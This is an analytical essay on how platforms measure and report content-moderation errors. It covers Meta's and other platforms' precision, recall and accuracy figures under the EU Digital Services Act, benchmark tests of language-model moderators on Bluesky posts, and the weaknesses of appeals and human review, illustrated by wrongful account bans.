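Meta began publishing worldwide figures for its mistakes in December 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. It adds that the company removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced in the quarter, and wrongly removed less than 0.1%. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports over 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram, which together come to more than half a million a day.

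The published figures can all be true at once. The percentages look very different because they divide the same mistakes by different totals. If fewer than 10% of Facebook's removals were wrong and there were 36.5 million wrong ones, Facebook must have removed at least 365 million items. The same reasoning gives about 125 million for Instagram. Together that is roughly 490 million removals, nearly 53 million of them mistakes. If people produced 200 billion items, the smallest number that "hundreds of billions" could reasonably mean, Meta removed about 0.25% of them and wrongly removed about 0.026%, or one in 3,800.

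About one removal in ten is wrong, and that is the relevant rate for someone who has just lost a post. The much smaller percentage is the chance that an average item is wrongly removed, and most items are things like birthday photographs that no classifier would flag. Wrongful removals are unlikely to be spread evenly across all items. If all 53 million had fallen on the 1% of items that discuss violence, sex or racism, about one in 38 of those items would have been wrongly removed. Meta doesn't publish a breakdown by subject, but the errors on quoted abuse and medical nudity suggest that people who write about these subjects lose a disproportionate number of posts by mistake.

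A single precision figure for the whole platform can also hide low precision on a policy with fewer removals. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items a quarter for spam but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 400 million spam items with 93% precision and 8 million incitement items with 60% precision. Overall precision is still above 92%, although two in five of the incitement removals are wrong. To count its false positives, Meta avoids this problem by measuring precision separately for each type of harm and adding up the resulting mistakes. This makes the total more reliable, but the total doesn't show how many mistakes fall under each type.

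By the end of the first half of 2026, Meta's precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Instagram seems to have improved noticeably, from up to 13% of removals being wrong to about 8%. Facebook had hardly changed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also mentions a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period.

None of these percentages can be compared with the December 2024 estimate to measure change over time. That estimate excluded large spam attacks, whereas the later method appears to include spam, which is probably easier to judge than satire or reporting. Including spam could raise precision even if decisions about difficult posts did not improve.

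### Rule errors counted as correct removals

To measure precision, people label each item in a sample of removed items as violating or not. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says they do this "according to our policies". Two people may label the same item, with a third to break a tie. This is a reasonable way to find enforcement errors, but it misses rule errors, because those removals followed the policy.

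Suppose Meta had removed 1,000 news reports for quoting a mourner who called a listed man "shaheed", which its old instruction counted as praise. Labellers applying that instruction would have marked all 1,000 removals as correct, and precision would have been 100%. The same removals made after Meta changed the rule would have counted as 1,000 mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues define a wrong removal as one that conflicts with the platform's own standard, and say that this is not the same as being wrong by any outside measure.

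Prevalence has the same limitation. In January 2025 Meta also dropped some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender. Posts that only the old rules banned no longer count as violations, however many people see them. If the prevalence of hateful content stays the same after such a change, people may be seeing as much abuse as before, or they may be seeing more, some of which Meta now allows.

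The tiebreaker also hides contested cases, because the statistics count a removal as simply right or wrong even when the first two labellers disagreed about it. A company could publish how often its labellers disagree, which would give some idea of how many removals are contested.

To measure rule errors, reviewers would have to ask a separate question, for example whether removing the item served the policy's stated aim. Meta's description of its method doesn't include this step. Meta can make exceptions under its newsworthiness allowance, but it documented only 44 between June 2024 and June 2025, 20 of them for politicians. Judging by its removal rate in late 2025, it removed billions of items over a similar period, so this few exceptions can't correct many rule errors.

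Even enforcement errors can go uncounted when everyone involved makes the same mistake. If the software applies a wrong interpretation of a policy and the people who audit it learned the policy from the same training materials, they may approve its mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues note that the people who hear appeals may share that interpretation. The platform would then report high precision and few successful appeals, just as it would if it were moderating well.

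### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15(1)(e) of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Very large platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, must also break accuracy down by language. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) notes that the Act doesn't explain how to interpret "accuracy". The early reports were also hard to compare for other reasons. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined eight platforms but couldn't compare all of them on every point because they had supplied different data.

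The European Commission then introduced a common template for reporting accuracy, precision and recall, and how they were measured. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the first results, for the second half of 2025, in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The last column of the table gives the share of items that violate the rules, calculated from each platform's three figures on the assumption that they all describe the same set of items.

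| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% at most |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3% to 10% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
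| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |

By TikTok's figures, its software has a recall of 93.8%, so it misses 6.2 of every 100 violations. Its precision is 97.6%, so it also makes about 2.3 wrongful removals for every 100 violations, for a total of 8.5 mistakes. Its accuracy is 91.8%, so 8.2% of all its decisions were mistakes. The 8.5 mistakes per 100 violations can equal 8.2% of all decisions only if about 96% of the items were violations.

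The 96% violation rate in TikTok's figures is too high to describe all its videos, so the company probably tested its software on items it had already removed or flagged. Facebook's figures fit a sample of all posts. This difference affects precision, which rises as violations become more common in the sample. The imaginary classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate had a precision of 48% when 1% of posts were violations. If 75% were violations, its precision would be 99.6%. X's near-perfect score is therefore no evidence that its software is better than Facebook's.

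The template's accuracy figure, by contrast, makes the software look better than it is. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its automated systems miss 48% of violations, because almost every post is acceptable and the software correctly leaves it alone. YouTube's accuracy is almost 99%, with a recall close to zero. That recall is very hard to reconcile with the company's 2020 statement that its software was the first to find 95% of the videos it removed. YouTube may be counting only what the software removes without human involvement. It reported advertisements separately, with a recall of 99.96%.

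Snapchat's reported precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe the same items. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 89% whatever the mix of good and bad posts, but the company reported 84%. It may have measured the figures on different samples or averaged them across countries.

Platforms can also choose what to compare the software's decisions with. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the rules allow a company to define accuracy as the share of removals that nobody successfully appealed. This figure costs nothing to calculate, but it improves whenever people give up on appealing or the company rejects more appeals. By this definition, YouTube's removals in the second quarter of 2020 were 98.6% accurate, although YouTube openly said it had accepted lower accuracy during that period. A company that pays people to check a random sample of removals is using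 a more honest method, but it will probably report a worse figure than one that relies on appeals.

The breakdown by language is also inconsistent. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, while Pinterest gave no breakdown. Country figures are a poor substitute for language figures, because if software often misjudges Turkish or Arabic posts by people living in Germany, the German average won't show it. A breakdown by official EU language would miss these errors too, since neither Turkish nor Arabic is one.

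It isn't clear which decisions count as automated. Platforms must also send the EU's public Transparency Database a record of each moderation decision. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but didn't mark a single decision in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions, including removals, on its own initiative under its terms of service, not counting those on advertisements, but the database held only 170,000 of them.

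Meta's figures show the problem even within one company. For the second half of 2025, it reported to the EU a precision of 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram. Its worldwide figures for the third quarter were "more than 90%" and "more than 87%", which it summed up as about one mistake in ten removals. The EU template covers only automatic removals, while the worldwide figures also cover decisions by human reviewers. The published percentages don't show whether the software is more precise than the reviewers, perhaps because it handles the obvious cases, or whether Meta's moderation works better in Europe than elsewhere.

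The Act also doesn't require a platform to say in advance how many mistakes it will tolerate. Agarwal and colleagues show how appeals could be used to test such a commitment. Suppose a company promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them on appeal. Those reversals amount to 4.7% of removals, so the company has missed its target, and nobody needs to check a sample to prove it. This would be true even if a third of the reversals didn't correct real mistakes. But the test only works if users appeal often enough. YouTube's users appealed fewer than 3% of removals in the spring of 2020, so the company could have made the same promise and passed this test even if every appeal had succeeded.

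## Language models that read the policy

A language-model moderator receives the text of the policy with every post, so the platform can change the model's decisions by editing that text. A classifier cannot be corrected this way because it does not contain the wording of the rule it enforces.

### Policy in, verdict out

The software first assembles a prompt, a long text containing the policy, the post and a question. Majumdar and colleagues wrote one to test models on posts from Bluesky. They began by telling the model that it was an expert moderator, then gave the policy as numbered categories, such as S1 for porn, S9 for threats and S0 for posts that need no action. The post's words and pictures came next. The model had to answer with one category and a confidence from 1 to 5. In a second message, the researchers asked for a short explanation and exact quotations from the policy.

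The model produces each answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from everything before it. What it has learned about slang or sarcasm comes from its general training, and the rule comes from the prompt. Its weights do not change from one post to the next.

In the case of the woman who copied out a stranger's insult, the prompt would contain her caption ("I have reported him") and Meta's exception for people who repeat an insult to condemn it. A correct answer would be "no violation", with the exception quoted as the reason.

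Revising a rule is easier with a language model than with a classifier. When Meta stopped presuming that "shaheed" was praise, any classifier trained on the old decisions would have needed new labels. With a language model, someone can replace the old instruction with the three signs of violence, and the new rule applies to the next post. A badly worded edit would take effect just as quickly. Majumdar and colleagues call the effect of policy changes on models' decisions an open question.

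A prompt can also state the rule's purpose, which might help with rule errors. If the woman posts the insult without a caption, a prompt stating that the policy exists to protect people like her could lead the model to leave the post up. But the platform must then decide whether the model may depart from the rule's wording when it conflicts with the purpose. If it may, the platform is again enforcing a standard, and the results will be less predictable.

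### 4,000 posts from Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues call their test ModerationBench. It has four groups of 1,000 posts.

| Group | How the researchers chose the posts | Share they judged to break the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Evenly from March to December 2025 | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Equal numbers for nine labels that Bluesky had applied | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that most resembled the moderated ones | 34.6% |
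| Safe | From verified news, scientific, academic, government and charity accounts | 0% |

Two of the researchers labelled every post separately and settled disagreements by discussion or by asking a third researcher. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.81. None of them was a professional moderator, and they read each post without seeing the rest of its thread.

They judged that about 16% of the posts Bluesky had labelled were safe. The earlier Bluesky audit, by an overlapping team, found the same share in a sample that also weighted rare and common labels equally.

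The researchers tested twelve general models with four versions of the policy. The shortest, at 242 words, gave only the names and definitions of the labels. The others added Bluesky's published reasons, detailed rules on what each label covers, or both. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet helped draft the detailed rules for the labels that software applies, based on the documentation for Hive's classifier.

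Models given only definitions flagged far more of the random posts than the researchers had. Detailed rules reduced flagging in every model, roughly by half, and improved the combined score for precision and recall by up to 25%. Much of the detail is limits and exceptions. For example, the definition of "rude" covers crude language, but the detailed version exempts swearing at a situation rather than a person.

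Adding the reasons helped most models less, and a few flagged slightly more posts with both reasons and details than with details alone. Purposes may still be useful to a moderator, because the test measures enforcement errors and can't detect a reduction in rule errors. The researchers labelled posts strictly by Bluesky's definitions, so a model that used the purpose to avoid a bad result would have scored lower.

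Small changes to the prompt can affect more posts than there are violations. Two of the best open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, judged random posts under four versions of the policy. Each model's decision changed with the version on 4% to 5% of the posts, but only 2.7% of the posts broke the policy.

### What an F1 of 0.60 means in posts

The combined score is called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

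F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is low whenever precision or recall is low. A system with perfect precision and a recall of 0.12 has an F1 of only about 0.2, although the average of the two is 0.56. The table shows the results on random posts when the prompt contained the full policy. The last two columns convert the published scores into numbers of posts, assuming that 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the policy.

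| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right flags | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 18 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 18 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 17 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 16 | 35 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 3 | 0 |

Google's Gemini had the best score, yet nearly half of its flags were wrong. It flagged only about 1.5% of the acceptable posts, but those outnumbered violations 973 to 27. With the same prompt, its precision was 0.80 on the near-moderated posts and 0.88 on the moderated ones, where violations were much more common.

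The paper gives Bluesky's flag rate on random posts as 0.6% in one place and 0.3% in another. The reported recall of 0.12 fits only the lower figure, since six correct flags out of 27 violations would give a recall of 0.22. If Bluesky did make six correct flags, its F1 was about 0.36, and Gemini's was less than twice as high instead of nearly three times. The models' scores also fit 24 violations among 988 posts better than 27 among 1,000, perhaps because a few posts dropped out before scoring. In that case, Gemini would have flagged about 16 posts correctly and 13 incorrectly.

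The scores are imprecise because there are so few violations. Gemini's true recall on posts like these could plausibly range from about 50% to 80%.

Gemini had a higher F1 than Bluesky, but each made 24 mistakes. Gemini wrongly flagged 15 posts and missed nine violations, while Bluesky wrongly flagged none and missed 24. Gemini did better if missing a violation is worse than wrongly flagging a harmless post, which may be true for threats but may not be for rude replies. Some of Bluesky's misses probably reflect what it looks for. Its labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats also depend on people, who can't read every post.

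The near-moderated group is better evidence that Bluesky misses violations a model could find. Bluesky had labelled none of these posts, but the researchers judged that 346 of them broke the policy, and Gemini caught 87% of those. The researchers chose posts that resembled known violations, so the group can't be used to estimate how common missed violations are across the platform.

Cost may limit how widely platforms use such models. Running Gemini with the full policy cost about $41 for 4,000 posts, or one cent each. At that price, checking the 1.14 billion posts that the researchers collected from ten months of Bluesky would cost nearly $12 million, and checking 200 billion items in a quarter, a low estimate for Meta's platforms, would cost $2 billion. Large platforms would presumably use smaller models or check only the posts that cheaper software flags. Gemma 4, which a company can run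 on its own hardware, processed about 49 posts a minute.

The researchers also tried replacing the detailed rules with past decisions. When they gave Gemini ten typical posts for each label, its F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with the full policy. Gemma caught more violations this way, but its precision fell to 0.31 and it took over six times as long. The models did worse with the most similar past cases, which a lawyer might expect to be the most useful. Across ten models, the rate of wrong flags on acceptable random posts was 13.6% with typical examples and 28.7% with the most similar ones. The models often called harmless posts rude, apparently because the posts shared words or images with the rude examples, a kind of mistake that simple classifiers also make.

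### Reasons given after the verdict

A model's stated reason could help users and developers understand its decision. Majumdar and colleagues divided Bluesky's policy into 177 rules and recorded which ones the models quoted when explaining their verdicts on the moderated posts. Gemma 4 never quoted 50.3% of the rules, and Qwen3.5 never quoted 47.5%.

This doesn't prove that the models ignored half the policy, because many of the rules concern matters such as scams, copyright or evading a ban, which seldom arise in posts labelled for nudity or rudeness. A more serious problem is that the models gave their verdicts before explaining them, so the rules they quoted may not have led to those verdicts.

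The quotations were still informative when two models disagreed. When Gemma labeled a post rude and Qwen labeled it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions. Ordinary training labels don't include the part of the policy cited for each decision.

Two of the researchers then decided which model had been right in each dispute. They often disagreed with each other, with a kappa of only 0.27. When the models disputed whether a post was rude or safe, the researchers preferred the same decision in just 40% of cases. These look like contested cases, and seeing each side's reasons didn't settle them.

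### The right verdict under the wrong rule

A model can reach the expected verdict without applying the rule it was given. Most tests wouldn't reveal this, because a single "harmful" label often covers several kinds of violation. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested models on the same texts under three separate rules.

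| Rule | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| Appearance | Offensive or otherwise sensitive wording that is explicit, repeated, severe or dominant |
| Intention | An author who expresses, supports or encourages harmful behaviour |
| Demonstration | Practical guidance for harmful behaviour |

The existing datasets had no separate labels for these rules, so the researchers created them with a method called DECO. An older model, GPT-4.1, scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as how offensive its wording was and how much the author distanced themselves from the subject. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. For example, a text counted as breaking the appearance rule if its wording scored above 2 for offensiveness. Balagopalan and colleagues produced their factual labels for dogs and meals in much the same way, except that people did the scoring.

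The four models tested matched the appearance labels on only 57% to 63% of 20,000 online comments, mostly because they flagged too many. At least one model wrongly flagged the saying "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day".

With the intention rule, the models made the opposite mistake and missed most violations. GPT-5.2 found only 33% of the comments that broke the rule, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 25%. Both still classified more than 90% of all comments correctly, because few comments broke the rule. Models missed, for example, a text arguing against admitting more Somali refugees to Canada, which was hostile to the group but contained no threat. On a dataset from OpenAI, GPT-5.2 found 90% of the violations and Gemini 80%, so the share they find depends heavily on the material.

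The researchers also looked at texts that broke the intention rule or the demonstration rule but not both. In a set of conversations with chatbots, the models answered correctly under both rules for only 6% to 17% of such texts. One user asked how to kill somebody and get away with it. By the DECO labels, the question shows harmful intent but offers no guidance, yet Llama 3.1 said it broke both rules. Many platforms would want to block the question, so a test with one label for all harm would have counted Llama's answer as correct.

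All these scores depend on GPT-4.1's judgement. Five people checked 200 texts, with difficult cases overrepresented. Their majority verdict matched the DECO label 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration, so some of the models' apparent mistakes are probably mistakes in the labels. The researchers also chose how much swearing counts as mild by setting the cut-off at 2.

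Zhang and colleagues also say that models tend to flag quoted language. Their evidence is weak, because their published examples of wrongly flagged wording contain mild swearing and no clear quotations. The prompt for the appearance rule didn't mention quotation either. Gligorić and colleagues' experiments on use and mention are better evidence, though they tested older models.

### What a community description leaves out

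Much of what a community expects of its members isn't in its rules. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise the comments that a community values, using 75,000 comments posted in 15 Reddit communities in 2016 and 2017. Half were in the top 5% of their community by votes, and half were in the bottom 70%. In the basic test, a model received a comment and a description of the community, and predicted whether the comment was in the top 5%.

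With simple prompts, the models missed more than 80% of the valued comments. In a sample of mistakes the researchers read, GPT-4o had often rejected short jokes, casual swearing and gaming communities' in-jokes. GPT-4o did best when it was also given the comment being replied to, reaching a ROC AUC of 0.62. Guessing gives 0.5, and much smaller models trained separately on each community's votes averaged 0.74.

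The test was somewhat unfair to the prompted models. The question was about the top 5%, but half the test comments qualified, so a model that took the question literally would have answered yes too rarely. The prompted models also gave yes-or-no answers, which tend to score lower on ROC AUC than graded ones. But Gemma 3, a small model that the researchers had trained on the votes, also gave one-word answers, and it scored 0.65 on comments without further context, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4o.

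Upvotes differ from rules, since an unpopular comment normally stays up. The prompted models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, are also no longer current. But the result suggests that a model can learn unwritten expectations from examples. On Bluesky, the best model did about as well with written rules as with examples, probably because the reference labels followed written definitions, while a gaming community's upvotes on a joke do not.

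### Models designed to take any policy

Some developers train models to apply whatever policy a customer supplies. OpenAI introduced one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in 2025. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) lists versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI published the weights, so outsiders can run and test the model. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests both versions on policies supplied in the prompt, but it has models judge conversations, not social media posts.

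ModerationBench included Shieldstral, a model with three billion parameters that, like gpt-oss-safeguard, accepts different policies. It didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard itself. Given Bluesky's full policy, Shieldstral caught 96% of the violations among the random posts, but it flagged 34% of all the posts, and only 7% of its flags were right. A general-purpose model from Mistral flagged under 10% of the posts, and 22% of its flags were right. The Mistral model has eight times as many parameters, which may explain some of the difference.

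Llama Guard 4, which its developers trained on a fixed list of harms, was harder to adapt to a different policy. Replacing its list with Bluesky's policy raised its precision on random posts from 9% to 16%, but the general model it was based on reached 30%.

These results may not apply to gpt-oss-safeguard, whose larger version is 40 times the size of Shieldstral. But they show that a model can take a new policy as input and still apply it far too strictly. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test of image moderation under changing policies, warns against relying on such a model without human review.

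### Meta moves to AI-led enforcement

In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were built on large language models and that Meta would rely less on outside companies for human reviewers.

Meta says it will move to AI-led enforcement only when the technology has consistently done better than its existing systems in all its tests. Staff will still write the policies, evaluate the models and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. The new systems cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the earlier ones covered about 80 languages. Meta doesn't say how accurate the new systems are in each language, although the Oversight Board asked for that evidence in 2024.

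In early results, the company reported that its AI caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as people did, with a mistake rate over 60% lower. It also reported that another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal users' login details that no review team had caught.

In July, when Meta was answering complaints about wrongful bans, its spokesman Daniel Roberts said that the company's new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026).

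The effect that claim implies for users depends on whether "mistakes" includes missed violations. Suppose that staff reviewing a set of posts catch 900 out of 1,500 violations and wrongly remove 100 acceptable posts. An AI that catches 10% more violations would catch 990 and miss 510. If "mistakes" means only wrongful removals, 13% fewer would be 87. If it also includes the 600 violations that staff missed, staff made 700 mistakes, and 13% fewer would be 609. Subtracting the 510 violations that the AI missed leaves 99 wrongful removals, almost as many as staff made.

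Meta hasn't said which meaning it intended, which policies and languages the comparison covered, how many posts it included, or whether the staff and the AI judged the same posts. The AI could easily do worse than people on some policies despite a better average. Meta's published precision figures don't help, because they don't separate the new tools from the old.

Meta says it tests its models by comparing their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a sensible way to find enforcement errors, but like Meta's precision figures, it misses rule errors and any misreading of the policy that the reviewers and the model share.

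A lower error rate might not reduce the number of people affected, because software can judge far more posts than staff can. If an AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per thousand decisions but twice as many decisions, total mistakes rise by 74%.

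## Appeals and human review

An appeal can correct a wrongful removal only if the second review can reach a different decision. *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes two designs. Some platforms repeat the original review as closely as possible, with little or no extra information. This keeps the two decisions consistent, so the platform doesn't keep lifting and restoring the same penalty, but whatever caused the first mistake is likely to cause it again. Other platforms give the reviewer more information, such as the user's explanation and past record.

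### What a person can add

If the woman in the invented example had posted the stranger's insult without a caption, she could explain on appeal that he had sent it to her. A reviewer could then find the original message and see who had attacked whom. A language model can read an explanation too, but people can make one up, so somebody has to check whether it is true.

Human review helps even when a file matches a known image of child abuse. In half a year, LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to European authorities because of such matches, but manual review confirmed abuse material in only 31 cases. EFF, an American digital rights group, cited these figures in August 2022. A match is evidently weaker evidence than it sounds, although the number of cases is small and an unconfirmed case isn't necessarily an innocent one.

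EFF cited a Facebook study of 150 accounts that the company had reported for child sexual abuse material. The study found that 75% had shared the images without malice, for example out of outrage or as a bad joke. The images still had to be removed, but a human reviewer deciding what to do about the account can treat an outraged parent differently from an abuser.

A reviewer may also notice that a removal defeats the rule's purpose, but that helps only if she is allowed to act on it. Under Meta's old instruction on "shaheed", a second reviewer would have had to remove the grieving brother's post just as the first did. Such appeals can correct enforcement errors, but they can correct rule errors only if the reviewer can depart from the rule's wording or pass the case to someone who can.

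### Time, context and deference

In an eight-hour day, a reviewer can get through 960 cases at 30 seconds each, or 48 at ten minutes each. Thirty seconds is enough to see a nipple and read a short caption, but not to follow a long argument in slang or to check whether a hacker was using the account.

Appeals are much rarer than removals, so a platform can spend more time on each one. YouTube received 271,000 appeals in the third quarter of 2022. Ten minutes on each would have taken about 45,000 hours, or roughly 90 people working full time for the quarter. More users would probably appeal if they expected a proper hearing, but even several times as many reviewers would be a small number for a company of Google's size.

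Deference to automated flags is harder to detect than haste, because an audit that reports only overall accuracy can give the same score to a reviewer who confirms every flag and one who judges each post independently. Suppose nine out of ten flags are correct. A reviewer who confirms them all without looking at the posts is right 90% of the time, and so is one who ignores the flags but misjudges one post in ten. Out of 1,000 flagged posts, the first reviewer clears none of the 100 acceptable ones. The second clears 90 of them but also wrongly clears 90 of the 900 violations.

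A platform could measure how much reviewers defer to an automated flag by hiding the flag from half of them and having both halves judge the same posts. If those who saw the flag rejected 60 out of 100 acceptable posts and the others rejected 20, the flag would account for 40 of the first group's 60 mistakes. Meta's comparisons between its new AI and its staff don't measure deference or include the staff's error rate.

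### The photographs for the doctor

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed a painful swelling on his toddler's genitals. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) identifies him only as Mark. A nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment, and a doctor used them to diagnose the problem and prescribed antibiotics. But Mark's Android phone had also copied the pictures to his Google account, where a classifier built to find new images of child abuse flagged them.

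Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the photographs. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and pictures. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his phone number and couldn't receive the security codes for many of his other accounts.

People reviewed the photographs. The original article says that a moderator "would have reviewed" them, which describes Google's usual procedure, but the newspaper's follow-up that December, quoted in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*, says that human moderators judged the pictures to be violations. Mark then explained the infection in an appeal, and Google refused it a few days later without giving a reason.

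Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, later told the Times that reviewers hadn't seen a rash or redness. Paediatricians had taught the reviewers what to look for, but according to TechSpot, Google didn't consult medical experts about individual cases. The reviewers were looking for the medical reason in the picture, but the best evidence of it was the nurse's request and the doctor's diagnosis, which a photograph can't show.

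San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in Mark's Google account, including messages, searches and location history. Their investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". Mark asked him to tell Google, but he said there was nothing he could do. Mark then submitted the police report in another appeal, which also failed.

Google did not restore Mark's account after the police cleared him. The police were deciding whether he had committed a crime, and their finding did not oblige a private company to take him back as a customer. As a further reason, Google cited a video its staff had found while reviewing the rest of his account, which showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark couldn't remember the video, but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning. The police had access to the same material and still closed the case.

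Google said it followed American law in defining child sexual abuse material. By that standard, its decision on the photographs looks like an enforcement error, but Google stood by it. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who studies these crimes, agreed with the police that medical images don't qualify, since nobody abuses the child and the purpose isn't sexual.

A father in Houston lost his account the same week, after photographing his son at a paediatrician's request. A detective quickly cleared him after reading his messages to the doctor, but he didn't get his account back either. The American clearing house for abuse reports nevertheless counted both boys among the more than 4,260 "potential new child victims" that year.

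The same classifier can find abused children whose pictures aren't on any list. Two mistakes are also not enough to estimate its error rate. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021. Kate Klonick told the Times that most people would probably accept some false positives in exchange for finding abused children, but that companies need a "robust process" for clearing innocent people.

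Google has changed its appeals process. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023) quotes the Times on a mother in Colorado whose nine-year-old used her old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked. She got her account back after four months, after the newspaper raised the case. Google now says people review all newly identified abuse material before the company acts, and users can appeal twice, adding more information the second time. It may also give a warning or restrict some services instead of closing the account.

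### Wrongful bans in 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, Facebook and Instagram users in several countries began reporting sudden bans, many for alleged child sexual exploitation. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post that collects press reports, describes an Australian case and a Canadian one. The other two cases in the table come from ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* and PetaPixel's *Sports Photographer Has Instagram Account Wrongfully Banned by Meta* (2026).

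| User | Meta's accusation | Appeal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madison Archer, beautician, June 2025 | Child sexual exploitation, after she posted a video of herself with her daughter | Refused | Restored after ABC News in Australia contacted Meta |
| Diego Urbina, 2025 | Child sexual exploitation | Refused in under a minute, he said | Restored after ABC7 News contacted Meta |
| Jack Rastorfer, sports photographer, July 2026 | Sexualisation of children | Refused | Restored after a local television station contacted Meta |
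| Jasmine Ault, consultant, September 2026 | No specific rule given for her Facebook account | Closed within minutes, she said | Not restored when the press reported her case |

Meta admitted it was wrong about Archer and Rastorfer. It also told a Maryland family "We got this wrong" after banning an account devoted to their dogs, according to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*. Meta hasn't said what happened to Ault's account, which she suspects someone tried to hack. She paid for a Meta Verified subscription, hoping to reach a person, but got another chatbot, which closed her request.

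Hacking can make a ban look correct to anyone who checks only what an account has posted. The Next Web reported that Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her Meta accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. If the hackers posted such material, Meta was right to remove it but wrong to punish her. A reviewer would need the login records to tell who posted it.

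These stories show that ordinary appeals missed mistakes that another review could find. Meta agreed to review the account names that ABC7 sent, and then restored accounts whose owners had already appealed without success. The stories can't show how common wrongful bans are, because people with good cases are more likely to contact reporters, and stations like to broadcast the bans they helped to reverse.

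### Who decides the appeals?

In March 2026 Meta wrote that its expert teams make "the final decision on appeals of account disablement". It listed this among the things its move to AI would not change, so the claim seems to cover earlier appeals too.

Many users doubt that a person reviewed their appeals. In 2025 a designer named Tina Peterson told ABC7 that Meta had banned her over an account linked to her teenage son's cycling and skiing videos, and had made the ban permanent within 20 or 30 minutes of her appeal. Urbina reported a refusal in less than a minute. A person could hardly have examined an account in that time, so his appeal was probably either decided automatically or reviewed very cursorily. Camille Hanson, whose family runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers, waited a week before Meta refused her appeal. That is ample time for human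 review, but it doesn't show that any took place.

Both accounts could be true if "final decision" refers only to a last stage that many appeals never reach. But Meta told Hanson that she could not ask for another review, so the refusal was final for her. A person might also have approved the software's recommendation without examining the account. Meta's records should show whether anyone opened these cases, for how long, and what evidence they saw.

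When the New York Times asked about five wrongful bans, Meta's spokesman replied that the company's older tools had made them. That may well mean the new AI didn't cause those bans, though the older tools were automated too. The reply doesn't answer the complaint about appeals, because it explains what closed the accounts but not who refused to reopen them.

Public evidence shows that Meta banned some innocent people, refused their appeals, and reversed the bans when journalists asked about them, but it doesn't show how many of those refusals involved a person.

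### The Oversight Board's first account case

In June 2026 the Oversight Board upheld Meta's permanent ban on the Instagram user who had put a bullseye over a journalist's face. The case shows that human review can also miss violations. The journalist had to use her personal contacts at Meta to get the account reviewed. After her first complaint, staff removed a post that called her a "whore". They identified the two threats to shoot her and closed the account only after her second complaint.

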